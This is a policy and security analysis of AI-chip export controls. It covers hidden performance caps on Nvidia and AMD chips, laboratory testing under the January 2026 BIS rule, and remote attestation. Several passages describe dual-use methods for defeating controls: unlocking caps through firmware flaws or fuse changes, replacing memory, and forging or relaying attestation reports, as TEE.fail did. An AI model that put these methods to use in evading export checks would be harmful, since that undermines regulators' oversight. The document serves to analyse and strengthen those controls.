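The RTX 5090 D of early 2025 is a more worrying design for a regulator. It has as many active SMs as the RTX 5090 and the same memory. Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion AI operations per second and the RTX 5090 D at 2,375 trillion. Both figures refer to 4-bit numbers and include the doubling from sparsity, which the rule excludes. The scores are therefore:

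- RTX 5090: 3,352 / 2 × 4 = 6,704
- RTX 5090 D: 2,375 / 2 × 4 = 4,750

Since all the SMs are still active, the cap must limit how fast the tensor cores work. The half-speed limit on older GeForce cards is a cap of this kind, and a flaw in signed firmware was enough to remove it. Nvidia may have used something stronger here. If it did not, a similar flaw would let a card that needs no licence run well above the threshold.

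### Memory that repair shops can replace

The US tightened its rules again soon after the RTX 5090 D launched, ending its sales. Nvidia then released the RTX 5090 D v2, with 24 GB of memory instead of 32, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia humilié ?* reports. Nvidia also narrowed the connection between chip and memory from 512 to 384 bits, so the card can read a quarter less data per second at the same memory speed.

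Gaming cards carry their memory as separate chips on the circuit board. Chinese workshops soon began moving the GPU to a new board with more memory and a modified BIOS, the firmware that starts the card. The modified card has 48 GB, according to Telepolis' *Chiny zatrzasnęły drzwi. Najbardziej ucierpi na tym NVIDIA*. That is twice the capped amount and 50% more than the full-speed RTX 5090 has. Telepolis does not explain how the card accepts a modified BIOS when Nvidia signs its firmware. The workshops may have found a setting that the signature does not cover, or a version that Nvidia had signed for another product.

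The extra capacity is valuable for AI work. A model needs two gigabytes for every billion 16-bit parameters, so 24 GB holds at most 12 billion parameters and 48 GB holds 24 billion, with no room left for the text the model is working on. A rebuild does not necessarily make the card faster, because the new board can add memory chips but the narrower connection is a limit within the GPU itself. Neither outlet reports that the workshops widened it, and neither gives test results.

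The same trade exists for cards without an export cap. Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* describes a rebuilt RTX 5090 with three times its original memory, offered for less than $4,000. The listing is weak evidence that the card works as described, but the evidence that people have the skills to modify cards is better. For GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), reporters travelled through Asia and found independent repair shops that salvage parts from dead boards of banned GPUs and modify cards by hand.

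Like Kate's fault injection, a rebuild takes labour and parts for every card, but workshops can do it routinely. Memory capacity does not count towards TPP or performance density, so the rebuilt card has the same legal score as before. Data-centre chips are harder to rebuild because their memory sits inside the package, beside the die, and replacing it takes equipment closer to a chip factory's than a repair shop's.

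The rebuilt cards may have helped to turn Beijing against the model. Chinese customs put the RTX 5090 D v2 on a list of banned goods on 15 May 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. Telepolis suggests that the 48 GB versions had drawn the attention of the government, which wants companies to use Chinese AI chips. Other industry sources thought that Beijing objected to receiving a degraded product. Both explanations are speculation, and the ban itself is in dispute. *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that the card maker Colorful denied three weeks later that China had ever banned the card.

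### Leaving out half the silicon

Nvidia has considered one chip for China that owners could not have restored to full speed. The B300, its top data-centre chip of 2025, joins two large dies in one package. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Nvidia was working on a version, provisionally named the B30A, with a single die and about half the computing power.

No change to firmware or software could have restored the missing die. An owner might still have tried to enable the spare SMs on the remaining die, but makers switch off only a small share of SMs to allow for defects, so this would have recovered at most a few percent of the B300's speed. An inspector could have confirmed the reduction without Nvidia's help by opening or X-raying a sample and counting the dies.

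This did not help Nvidia under the US rules. Halving the silicon halves both TPP and die area, so the B30A would have had the same performance density as the B300. The B300 is so fast that even half its TPP is several times the 4,800 threshold. Nvidia therefore needed the government's permission to sell the B30A, and in November 2025 the press reported that the White House would refuse. The objection was that the chip would have been far faster than the H20, not that the cap was in doubt.

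In late 2025 President Trump instead approved sales to China of the H200, an older chip that Nvidia had not slowed for export, and the government attached licence conditions. By May 2026 Beijing had not allowed its AI companies to buy the chip, according to Tom's Hardware.

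## Laboratory testing before export: the US rule of January 2026

Since 15 January 2026, exporters who want a licence to sell the H200 or a similar chip to China have needed an independent laboratory to confirm the chip's figures before shipments leave the United States. Under earlier US rules, a chip's score was based on figures its maker published.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule covers chips with a computing score (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. BIS used to presume it would refuse licences to sell such chips to China. If the exporter meets a list of conditions, BIS now decides case by case. It still presumes refusal for faster chips.

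Most of the conditions concern supply and customers. For example, sales to China must not delay American customers' orders, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that military users cannot rent the chips remotely.

The new policy also applies only to exports that start in the United States. Nvidia's manufacturer makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must first be shipped to the United States for testing. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that they would presumably incur a 25 percent tariff on arrival. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the tariff as the reason for this route. If the memo is right, the government wanted testing in the United States at least partly for the revenue.

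### What the laboratory confirms

The laboratory must confirm four figures that the exporter declared in the licence application: the TPP, the total memory bandwidth, the interconnect bandwidth and the amount of memory inside the package. Each measured value must be at or below the declared one.

Exporters must also declare the chip's peak power consumption, but BIS does not require the laboratory to confirm it. Confirmation would be useful, because low power draw under a supposedly full load was one of the few outward signs of hidden capacity in the CMP 170HX mining card.

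The rule does not explain how to confirm a chip's TPP. TPP is a theoretical peak, so a benchmark result below the declared figure proves little, and the laboratory has to calculate the peak from the chip's active units and clock speed. The laboratory may also need to be precise. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS names as an example, has a TPP of 20,800, so a clock speed 1 percent higher would put it over the limit.

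The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo may control it. The laboratory may not hold a stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, or gain anything from the export except its fee.

The fee could still compromise the laboratory's independence. The exporter chooses the laboratory and presumably pays it, so a strict laboratory could lose business to a more lenient one. Company auditors have the same problem. BIS's main safeguard is its power to revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time, for any reason. Exporters that use the laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they name a qualified replacement, which gives them a reason to avoid laboratories that BIS might distrust.

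Before any export, the exporter must obtain a certificate from the laboratory and submit it to BIS. BIS can also check the exporter's statements itself, "using any methods it deems appropriate".

Exporters must also explain specification changes, so if a maker lowers a model's TPP between two shipments, BIS learns that the later chips may still have the silicon to run at the earlier speed. But a maker that slowed a chip from the first unit, or sold the slower version under a new name, would probably have no change to explain.

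### How many chips to test

The laboratory must review every shipment, but BIS's introduction to the rule allows it to test a representative sample instead of every chip. BIS says the laboratory should choose the sample, which prevents the exporter from handing over only chips it knows will pass. BIS does not say how large the sample should be.

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the chips in a large shipment are faster than declared, and that the laboratory tests *n* chips at random. The probability that it finds at least one of the faster chips is

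1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the chips are faster than declared, a sample of 100 finds at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. To reach 95 percent, the laboratory has to test 299 chips. Rarer deviations require larger samples:

| Share of chips faster than declared | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
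| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

If all 299 sampled chips pass, the laboratory can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of the shipment deviates. The size of the shipment barely affects this result as long as it is much larger than the sample. A shipment of 75,000 chips could therefore pass and still contain about 750 faster ones.

Splitting the order into smaller shipments would not help a dishonest exporter. Suppose the 75,000 chips travel in 15 shipments of 5,000, and the laboratory tests 299 from each. If the exporter puts all 750 faster chips in one shipment, they make up 15 percent of it and the laboratory will almost certainly find at least one. If the exporter spreads them evenly, the laboratory has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one in each shipment.

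These figures assume that the exporter ships the same batch of chips that the laboratory sampled. The rule does not require anyone to record serial numbers or seal the crates after the test, so an exporter could swap some of the chips.

### Why a larger sample does not reveal a shared cap

Now suppose the maker has slowed every chip in the same way and the cap is active during the test. No chip runs faster than declared, so *p* is zero and the formula gives zero for any sample size. The laboratory could test all 75,000 chips, find none faster than declared and issue an accurate certificate, even if the owner could double the chips' speed a week later.

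Examining a few chips more closely would be more useful. If all the chips share a die design and firmware, most of what a laboratory learns by taking one apart applies to the others. The laboratory needs more than one chip because defects and fuse settings differ from chip to chip.

The laboratory can start by calculating a ceiling, the score the chip would reach if every unit on its die worked. The H200's die has 144 SMs, of which Nvidia enables 132. At the same clock speed, the ceiling is

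15,832 × 144 / 132 = 17,271

This is still well below the limit of 21,000. An owner who enabled every SM would also have to raise the clock speed by 22 percent to reach it, so hidden capacity is not a serious concern for the H200.

The MI325X is closer to the limit. AMD builds it with 320 compute units, its counterpart to SMs, and enables 304. The ceiling is

20,800 × 320 / 304 = 21,895

An owner who enabled three of the 16 spare units would put the chip above the limit. AMD presumably disabled these units to allow for defects, so some won't work. The gain would be at most about 5 percent, which would affect the chip's legal status more than its usefulness.

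A chip slowed specially for China could have much more hidden capacity, but the January rule gives makers little reason to build one. According to its summary, the rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. The total TPP of a product exported to China also may not exceed half the total that American customers have received, and BIS defines the product by its specifications. A slowed version would therefore need its own American buyers, who would have little reason to choose it over the full-speed chip. These sales conditions probably do more than the laboratory test to keep hidden capacity out of licensed shipments.

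BIS would need to ask for other tests if it wanted laboratories to check a chip like the H20, which has most of its tensor-core speed disabled.

### Tests that could reveal hidden capacity

Five methods could help, and they differ in how much cooperation they need from the maker.

| Method | What the laboratory needs from the maker | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Speed tests in every number format and at every power setting | A list of the modes the chip supports | A cap that stays active in every mode |
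| Fuse readout | A map of the fuses, a way to read them and the factory's record for each chip | Caps in firmware |
| Die imaging | Nothing except sample chips, though layout files allow a finer comparison | Where the cap sits and how strong its protection is |
| Review of design documents and firmware source code | Full access to both | Errors the reviewers overlook |
| A paid attempt to break the cap | Sample chips, and ideally documents to save time | Attacks that need more time, skill or equipment than the team has |

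The CMP 170HX is a good test case for these methods, because researchers have since shown how much capacity Nvidia had hidden in it.

Speed tests would have raised suspicion about the mining card, because its 32-bit speed rose about sixteenfold when a program avoided one slow instruction, and only a deliberate cap would explain that gap. On an uncapped chip, speeds in different modes usually have simple ratios, such as twice the speed for numbers half as long, so a laboratory can look for modes that are slower than expected. Testing both lengths of running total would reveal the half-speed limit on GeForce cards in the same way. But the mining card's tensor cores apparently did not work at all until the software unlock of 2026, so no speed test in 2021 could have measured them.

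A fuse readout would have shown that Nvidia had disabled 58 of the card's 128 SMs. A laboratory could also have learned from the fuses that most of the disabled SMs worked, but only if the fuses record why Nvidia disabled each one and the laboratory had Nvidia's fuse map.

If the chip's own firmware reports the fuse values, the laboratory also has to trust the firmware. The laboratory can instead try to read the fuses physically. In 2024, a team from the security firm IOActive recovered data from a chip's one-time-writable memory by opening the chip and examining it with an ion beam. The team did this for a contest held by Raspberry Pi, a maker of small computers. This method destroys the chip, so it suits only a few samples.

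Of the tests that don't need Nvidia's help, die imaging would have revealed the most about the mining card. The laboratory opens the package, removes layers of material and photographs the circuits. SMs are large and repeat in a regular pattern, so the laboratory can count them in the image and compare the total with the number that software reports as active. On this card it would have counted 128 SMs, with only 70 active. The A100, which uses the same die, scores 4,992 with 108 SMs, so all 128 would score at most about 5,900. That is more than seven times the 808 the card scored as sold.

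Checking smaller details takes much more work. In 2023 a team from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy compared electron-microscope images of four chips with their design files, some of which colleagues had secretly altered. The team found 37 of 40 changes. The three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, and current AI chips have much smaller features. A similar comparison could reveal a hidden circuit that bypasses a fuse on an AI chip, but only if the maker supplied its layout files.

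Images do not show how easily an owner could enable the spare units. A reviewer with the design documents could have noticed, while there was still time to change the circuit, that blowing more of the mining card's fuses relaxes some restrictions.

Some makers allow outsiders this kind of access. Google's engineers spent nine months reviewing the source code and design of a system Intel built to isolate customers' programs on shared servers. In 2023 they reported 81 possible lines of attack and ten confirmed security flaws. Google is a large customer of Intel's, which gave both companies a reason to cooperate. A testing laboratory has no such influence unless BIS makes access a condition of the licence. The laboratory would also have to check that the firmware on the chip comes from the source code it reviewed, for example by compiling the code itself and comparing the result.

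Finally, a regulator can pay people to try to break the cap. Raspberry Pi ran a similar contest, offering $20,000 to anyone who could extract a secret from the one-time-writable memory of its RP2350 chip. The chip had countermeasures against fault injection, but four entries succeeded within about five months, all with physical access to the chip. The RP2350 costs around a dollar, so contestants could afford to destroy many. *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions*, in The Korea Herald, gives Reuters' price of about $27,000 for an H200, so ruining 20 of them would cost $540,000. A regulator might therefore have to ask the maker for free samples.

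A failed attack does not prove that a cap is secure, so the regulator needs to know how much effort went into each attempt. This also helps it judge successful attacks, which may matter little if they take weeks per chip. Laboratories that certify smart cards already rate attacks by factors that include the time, expertise and equipment they took. For an AI chip, they could also report how many samples they destroyed and whether the finished method can be distributed as a download. The laboratory would have to repeat at least part of the work when the maker changed the firmware.

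A regulator does not need all five methods for every chip. If imaging shows that a chip's ceiling is comfortably below the legal limit, as with the H200, even a successful unlock would not take it over the limit. The more expensive methods are worth using only when enabling the spare silicon could do so.

### Testing and licences in 2026

Exporters must give BIS their laboratory's name, address and certificates, but the rule does not require anyone to publish these or the test method. Most of the public information is about licences and shipments.

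In November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licence data for AI chips from Nvidia and AMD. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026. They include 75,000 H200s for Alibaba, but the records list that order and several others as "not shipped" (Mathur, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, 2026). Neither the committee's announcement nor Mathur's article names a testing laboratory or mentions a failed test.

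Shipments began slowly. Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. James puts each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

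By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Reuters figures in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. If these chips left the United States under the January rule, laboratories must have certified every shipment, doing most of the work in the four months after Kessler's testimony. They would have had to certify about 5,000 chips a day, which would have been practical only if they tested a sample of the chips.

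Nvidia's reported sales imply a lower number. The company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's Hopper generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. At $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have counted the remaining chips as sales, or the Hong Kong figure may be too high.

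On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason. The day before, BIS had issued an interim rule on a different problem, Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

There are also doubts about how strictly BIS handled the licences. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a report by The Information, in which anonymous sources said that Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, in some cases over other departments' objections. If this is true, it matters for testing too, because the laboratories' independence depends largely on BIS's willingness to disqualify a careless laboratory and hold up exports.

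In early 2026 the Commerce Department also let the buyers comment on its proposed licence conditions. It shared them with Nvidia, which passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, according to a summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). It is unclear whether the department accepted any of the Chinese companies' edits. The department said that it has long consulted licence applicants in this way, and that the result was "a lengthy and robust set of licence conditions".

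### Declared speed and later modification

The rule improves checks on declared specifications. A competent laboratory can catch a faster model sold under the H200's name, or a batch that leaves the factory without its cap by mistake. Nvidia made a similar mistake in 2021, when it released a driver without a working mining limiter. Later inspectors can also compare their own measurements with the independent figure on the certificate.

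The four figures that the laboratory must confirm all describe performance. The rule does not require a test of the chip's protection against tampering, although the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) says that the test verifies a product's "performance and security".

Most published criticism concerns the buyers instead. Tang and Tran argue that the licence conditions will be hard to audit once the chips are in China, where buyers can pass them on or hide who uses them. Jay Goldberg, an analyst quoted by The Korea Herald, called the rule "a Band-Aid" and also expected enforcement problems. These critics have some support from a Reuters report, cited by Khaleej Times, that a blacklisted Chinese university with military ties bought H200s in October 2026.

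Neither the rule nor the two criticisms address owners who make their chips faster. The rule does not require the maker to explain what keeps a chip at its declared speed, or forbid the buyer to alter the firmware or fuses. The 2022 rule at least covered links that were "programmable" to a higher rate. Individual licences may forbid modification, but BIS would find that as hard to check in China as the other licence conditions.

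BIS's power to check exporters' statements by any method does not solve this problem, because the statement is true if a capped chip runs at its declared speed when it leaves the country. BIS would also have to ask exporters how many units are on the die, how many are enabled, and whether fuses, firmware or the driver disables the rest. A laboratory could check the number of units on the die by imaging a single chip. If the ceiling were above the limit, BIS could require an attempt to break the cap before granting the licence.

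## Asking the chip to report its own state: remote attestation and attacks on it

A laboratory certificate describes a chip on the day of the test. Remote attestation could give a regulator evidence later, when the chip is in a foreign data centre. The chip sends a signed report about its identity and the firmware it is running, and the regulator checks the report remotely.

Nvidia offers attestation on its data-centre GPUs as part of confidential computing. A company renting a cloud GPU wants evidence, before it sends any data, that the GPU is genuine and has not been tampered with. The GPU's protection works only alongside a host processor with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer. Intel's version for servers is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

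### From the fused key to the checked report

Gu and colleagues traced how an H100 proves its identity and state. In outline, the process works as follows.

1. At the factory, Nvidia burns the chip's unique secret key into fuses and signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.

2. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of its firmware. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and changing one bit of the data gives a completely different hash. Engineers call these hashes, and similar ones of the chip's configuration, measurements.

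3. The chip combines its fused secret with some of the firmware measurements to produce a second key, the attestation key. Different firmware leads to a different attestation key, so altered firmware cannot simply use the old one.

4. The verifier, the party that wants the report, sends the chip a random number called a nonce. The chip includes the nonce in its report, which prevents the owner from replying with a recording of an earlier one.

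5. The chip signs the report with its attestation key and sends it. The report has 64 measurement records and identifies the firmware and driver versions.

6. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate, of which it keeps its own copy. It also asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them.

7. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed reference files for those firmware and driver versions and compares each measurement with the permitted values. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

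According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the results include the hardware model, a unique device identifier, the firmware and driver versions, whether the measurements match, and whether secure boot and debugging functions are switched on. They do not include the chip's speed, clock rate or number of active SMs, so a regulator would have to infer the state of a cap from the measurements.

### What a report could show about a cap

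If a cap is in firmware, a report can show that the chip has loaded a version that applies the cap. This would help when owners decline a corrected version, as the GeForce unlocks showed they can. A regulator could require the corrected version, and any chip still running the old one would fail its next check. Nvidia could also revoke the certificate for the old version's reference file, so that other verifiers would stop accepting that version.

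Newer firmware may also be harder to remove. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that Hopper servers with firmware version 1.8.0 or later do not support downgrading to 1.7.1 or earlier. It does not say whether the chip blocks the older firmware or Nvidia only advises against installing it.

A report can reveal some changes to fuses too. Nvidia repairs certain Hopper GPUs by blowing fuses that permanently switch off faulty memory channels. Nvidia says in an advisory that this changed the chips' measurements, and that repaired GPUs could fail attestation until their owners installed a newer driver. A report might therefore also reveal that an owner had blown fuses to gain performance, as Kate did on the CMP 170HX.

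What an attestation report shows about a performance cap depends on which fuses the chip measures. On an H200, 12 of the 144 SMs are disabled, and which 12 varies with the defects on each die. There are about 10¹⁷ possible patterns, or more than 150 million if Nvidia can disable SMs only in pairs. A hash of the whole pattern would differ on almost every chip, and no shared reference file could list all the permitted values. So Nvidia's reports probably either omit the fuses that control individual SMs or reduce them to something simpler, such as a count.

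A regulator could avoid needing a shared list by having the laboratory save each chip's measurements before export. Later reports from the same chip should match that record, apart from approved updates. But this would reveal newly enabled SMs only if the measurements cover the relevant fuses.

The GPU's attestation report does not cover caps in the driver. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user described loading a modified driver and finding that the GPU still passed attestation. A reply explained that the GPU measures its stored start-up firmware, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself. An owner could therefore lift a driver cap without changing the GPU's report. The host processor's TEE could measure the driver, but the regulator would then have to trust the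 host processor as well.

### What a passing report leaves open

A matching hash shows that the chip loaded the approved firmware, but the approved firmware may contain a flaw. The GeForce unlocks left Nvidia's signed firmware unchanged, so its hash would have stayed the same.

To detect this kind of unlock, the chip would have to measure the protected setting itself when it receives the challenge. A regulator can't tell from a hash what it covers, so would need Nvidia's description of all 64 records to find out whether any includes the settings that determine the chip's speed.

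Some unlocks, like the GeForce ones, are temporary. The owner of a chip with a similar weakness could restart it, let it send a truthful report and unlock it again. To counter this, a regulator could send challenges at random times, with a deadline too short to allow a restart. If the report covered the altered setting, a chip unlocked half the time would pass ten such checks with a probability of 0.5¹⁰, about one in a thousand. However, honest owners would also miss a short deadline if their chips were switched off or offline.

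Attestation also provides no information about chips that send no report. An owner of 1,000 chips could connect 900 of them and run the other 100 elsewhere. If the regulator has a list of every exported chip, it will notice that 100 have not reported, but it won't know whether they are broken, resold or unlocked.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's attestation requires data-centre parts and is not available to someone renting a consumer Blackwell card. This would exclude the RTX 5090 D, a gaming card whose limit on tensor-core speed a regulator would have good reason to check.

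### When the owner is the adversary

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a trusted execution environment (TEE) separates three roles: running the chip, securing it and controlling the data on it. Typically, a cloud provider runs the chip, its maker secures it, and a customer controls the data. Under an export cap, the buyer usually runs the chip and controls the data, and may want the chip's report on its own state to be false.

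| | Cloud customer | Export regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Possible attacker | The cloud provider's staff or another customer | The chip's owner |
| What the check protects | The customer's data and models | A limit on the chip's speed |
| How long the protection must last | While the data is on the chip | As long as the chip is useful |
| Response to a failed check | The customer withholds its data | The regulator must investigate the owner |
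| Chips the attacker can afford to ruin | Few, since only certain chips hold the data | Some of the thousands the owner may have |

If a check fails, a cloud customer can protect itself at once by sending the chip no data. A regulator is checking a chip that the owner already has, so a failed check matters only if it can lead to something the owner wants to avoid, such as losing future shipments.

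CNAS gives Google's data centres as an example of remote verification in everyday use. But Google both owns and checks those chips, so it has no reason to fake the results. Attestation that works there might fail against an owner who wants to deceive the verifier.

Research on AI attestation often adopts the cloud industry's assumptions. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for proving facts about AI models, assumes the H100's hardware is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks, including swapping one GPU for another. An export regulator could not make either assumption.

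*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. It classes attestation built on existing commercial products as a near-term option. A version that could withstand a government with physical access to the chips still needs research and development, though Ansari thinks the gap is narrowing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) also lists anti-tamper hardware as an unsolved problem.

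Nvidia's confidential computing supports multiple GPUs on Blackwell, so Ansari's claim that its main limitation is a lack of such support is out of date for those chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that encrypt the links between GPUs and combine the GPU's report with the host processor's. Multi-GPU support matters more for proving how a developer trained a model on many chips than for checking a cap, because a regulator checking a cap can ask each chip for a separate report.

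### The physical attacks of 2025

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the TEEs in current Intel and AMD server processors. The attacker needs physical access to the server and places a device between the processor and its memory to observe the data passing between them. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they built the equipment for less than $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable set-up at about $170,000.

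The processors encrypt their memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text. An observer who can't read the text can still see when it repeats, and the researchers used these repetitions to work out secret keys.

Researchers extracted a key used to authenticate the processor's attestation reports from a fully updated Intel machine. With this key, they could sign false reports that a program was running inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). They also extracted signing keys from a protected program on one of AMD's newest server processors.

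Two other attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks earlier (The Hacker News, 2025), but they worked on older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail was the first of the three to work on DDR5, which current servers use. All three relied on deterministic encryption, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

The researchers defeated Nvidia's attestation through the host processor, without extracting a key from a GPU. They presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as their own, together with a false report from the host. This let them run AI workloads with no TEE protection while passing Nvidia's attestation. The GPU's report was accurate for the GPU that signed it but gave no information about the machine running the workloads.

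The owner of capped chips could try something similar by passing a challenge meant for an unlocked chip to one that still has its cap. A regulator could prevent this by recording the identity of every exported chip and demanding a report from each. A capped chip cannot sign for another chip because it lacks the other chip's fused key. To fake reports for 1,000 unlocked chips, the owner would have to extract 1,000 keys or find a flaw that lets the chips sign false reports themselves.

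By contrast, TEE.fail needed only one stolen Intel key because the services it attacked accept reports from any genuine processor. With a list of chip identities, the owner would have to steal a key from every chip, just as Kate's fault injection has to be repeated on every chip.

The cost of extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU is unknown. TEE.fail's equipment connects to memory modules outside the processor's package. A data-centre GPU's memory is inside the package, and probing it there would risk destroying the chip. But the contest winners who extracted secrets from Raspberry Pi's RP2350 showed that an attacker who can ruin many chips can sometimes read one-time-writable memory.

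AMD and Intel both consider the attack outside the scope of their protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company does not plan to provide mitigations. Intel told the researchers that an update could not change the memory encryption in existing processors.

Their position is reasonable for a cloud customer who chooses a trustworthy provider. Chuang and colleagues advise users to choose one, and suggest accepting reports only from secure locations or from specific processors known to be in them. A regulator can use a list of approved chips, but it can't assume that the owner's building is secure against the owner.

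Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, because preventing all tampering is unrealistic. For attestation, this would mean that an owner might remove a cap but could not then make the chip pass as untouched. An owner who has extracted the chip's key can make an altered chip pass, so the key needs at least as much protection as the cap.

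### Security findings of 2026

An attack published in May 2026 extracted a processor's most important secret with software alone. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) concerns Milan, an older generation of AMD's EPYC server processors. These processors derive a different signing key for each firmware version from a single root secret, *s*. In simplified form, if *M* is the highest possible version number, the key for version *v* is

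Kᵥ = H⁽ᴹ⁻ᵛ⁾(s)

where H is a hash function and the exponent is the number of times the processor applies it. Hashing is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. Firmware that holds the key for version 5 can therefore compute the key for version 4, but not for version 6, so outdated firmware can't pass itself off as an update.

The researchers found that an attacker who could run code on outdated firmware could extract *s* itself. The attacker could then use *s* to compute the key for every version and forge a report that appears to come from a fully updated processor.

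The attack affects the host processor, not Nvidia's GPUs. But an H100 also derives its attestation key from a fused secret and its firmware measurements, so similarly, its reports can be trusted only if no firmware the chip has ever accepted exposes the secret. Once an owner has extracted the secret, installing corrected firmware does not make the chip's reports trustworthy again. Nvidia limits the risk by letting only one of the chip's security processors read the secret.

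Other 2026 findings concern the GPU's main memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses memory so intensively that bits flip in neighbouring cells. *GPUBreach* (2026) used this to gain control of memory on desktop and workstation GPUs. The researchers then recovered another program's private key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. In September, *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) reported that a further attack, GPUThor, undermines error correction, the defence Nvidia had recommended.

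The stolen keys in the GPUBreach experiment belonged to an encryption program, not to the GPU's attestation system, so the experiment is only indirect evidence against attestation reports. It does show that data in GPU memory can change without permission while the chip is running, which a start-up measurement would not reveal.

### Who holds the keys and reference values

Nvidia controls almost every part of the attestation process. It creates the root certificate, certifies the chips, signs the firmware and publishes the reference values. It also runs the service that shows whether a certificate is still valid.

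Using another company's verifier does not necessarily remove this dependence. Intel offers a service that checks a server's processor and GPU together, but Intel examines only the processor's report. It forwards the GPU's report to Nvidia and includes Nvidia's verdict in the result. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel's service issues no result.

A regulator or a foreign buyer can do more of the checking itself, because Nvidia also provides software for checking a report locally. A page by a working group of the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, shows that anyone can download the signed reference values by product and firmware version. A verifier that saved these values could compare the chip's measurements with them without sending the report to Nvidia. It would still need up-to-date revocation information, and a match would mean only that the chip runs what Nvidia has approved.

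Nvidia could misuse its position in two main ways. It could publish new reference values that approve firmware without the cap, so that an uncapped chip would pass. The repaired Hopper GPUs show, in a harmless case, that Nvidia can change which hardware states count as valid. It could also certify a key that it keeps outside any chip, and a computer program could then use that key to produce reports that appear to come from a GPU. There is no evidence that Nvidia has done either, but an agreement between rival governments could not rely on Nvidia's honesty alone.

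A foreign buyer may worry, conversely, that approved firmware contains undisclosed functions. Attestation cannot settle this, because it shows which firmware is running, not what the firmware does.

Access to the source code would help both the regulator and the buyer. A reviewer who could read the code and compile an exact copy of the firmware could compare the copy's hash with Nvidia's reference value. In the developer-forum thread, the user asked whether outsiders could reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, but the reply did not offer a way. Nvidia would have to release the code or show it to a reviewer both sides accept.

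Laboratories could also reduce the dependence on Nvidia's certificates. While testing a chip before export, the laboratory could send it a challenge and record the public key that verifies its answer. The regulator would then know that this key belongs to a physical chip the laboratory had tested, and could ignore any report that cannot be verified with a recorded key.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* proposes identifying a chip without any key from its maker. The method measures small differences in the timing of the chip's memory system, which serve as a fingerprint of that die. A regulator could use it to check that the chip in a foreign data centre is the one the laboratory tested. But the fingerprint does not show which firmware the chip is running.

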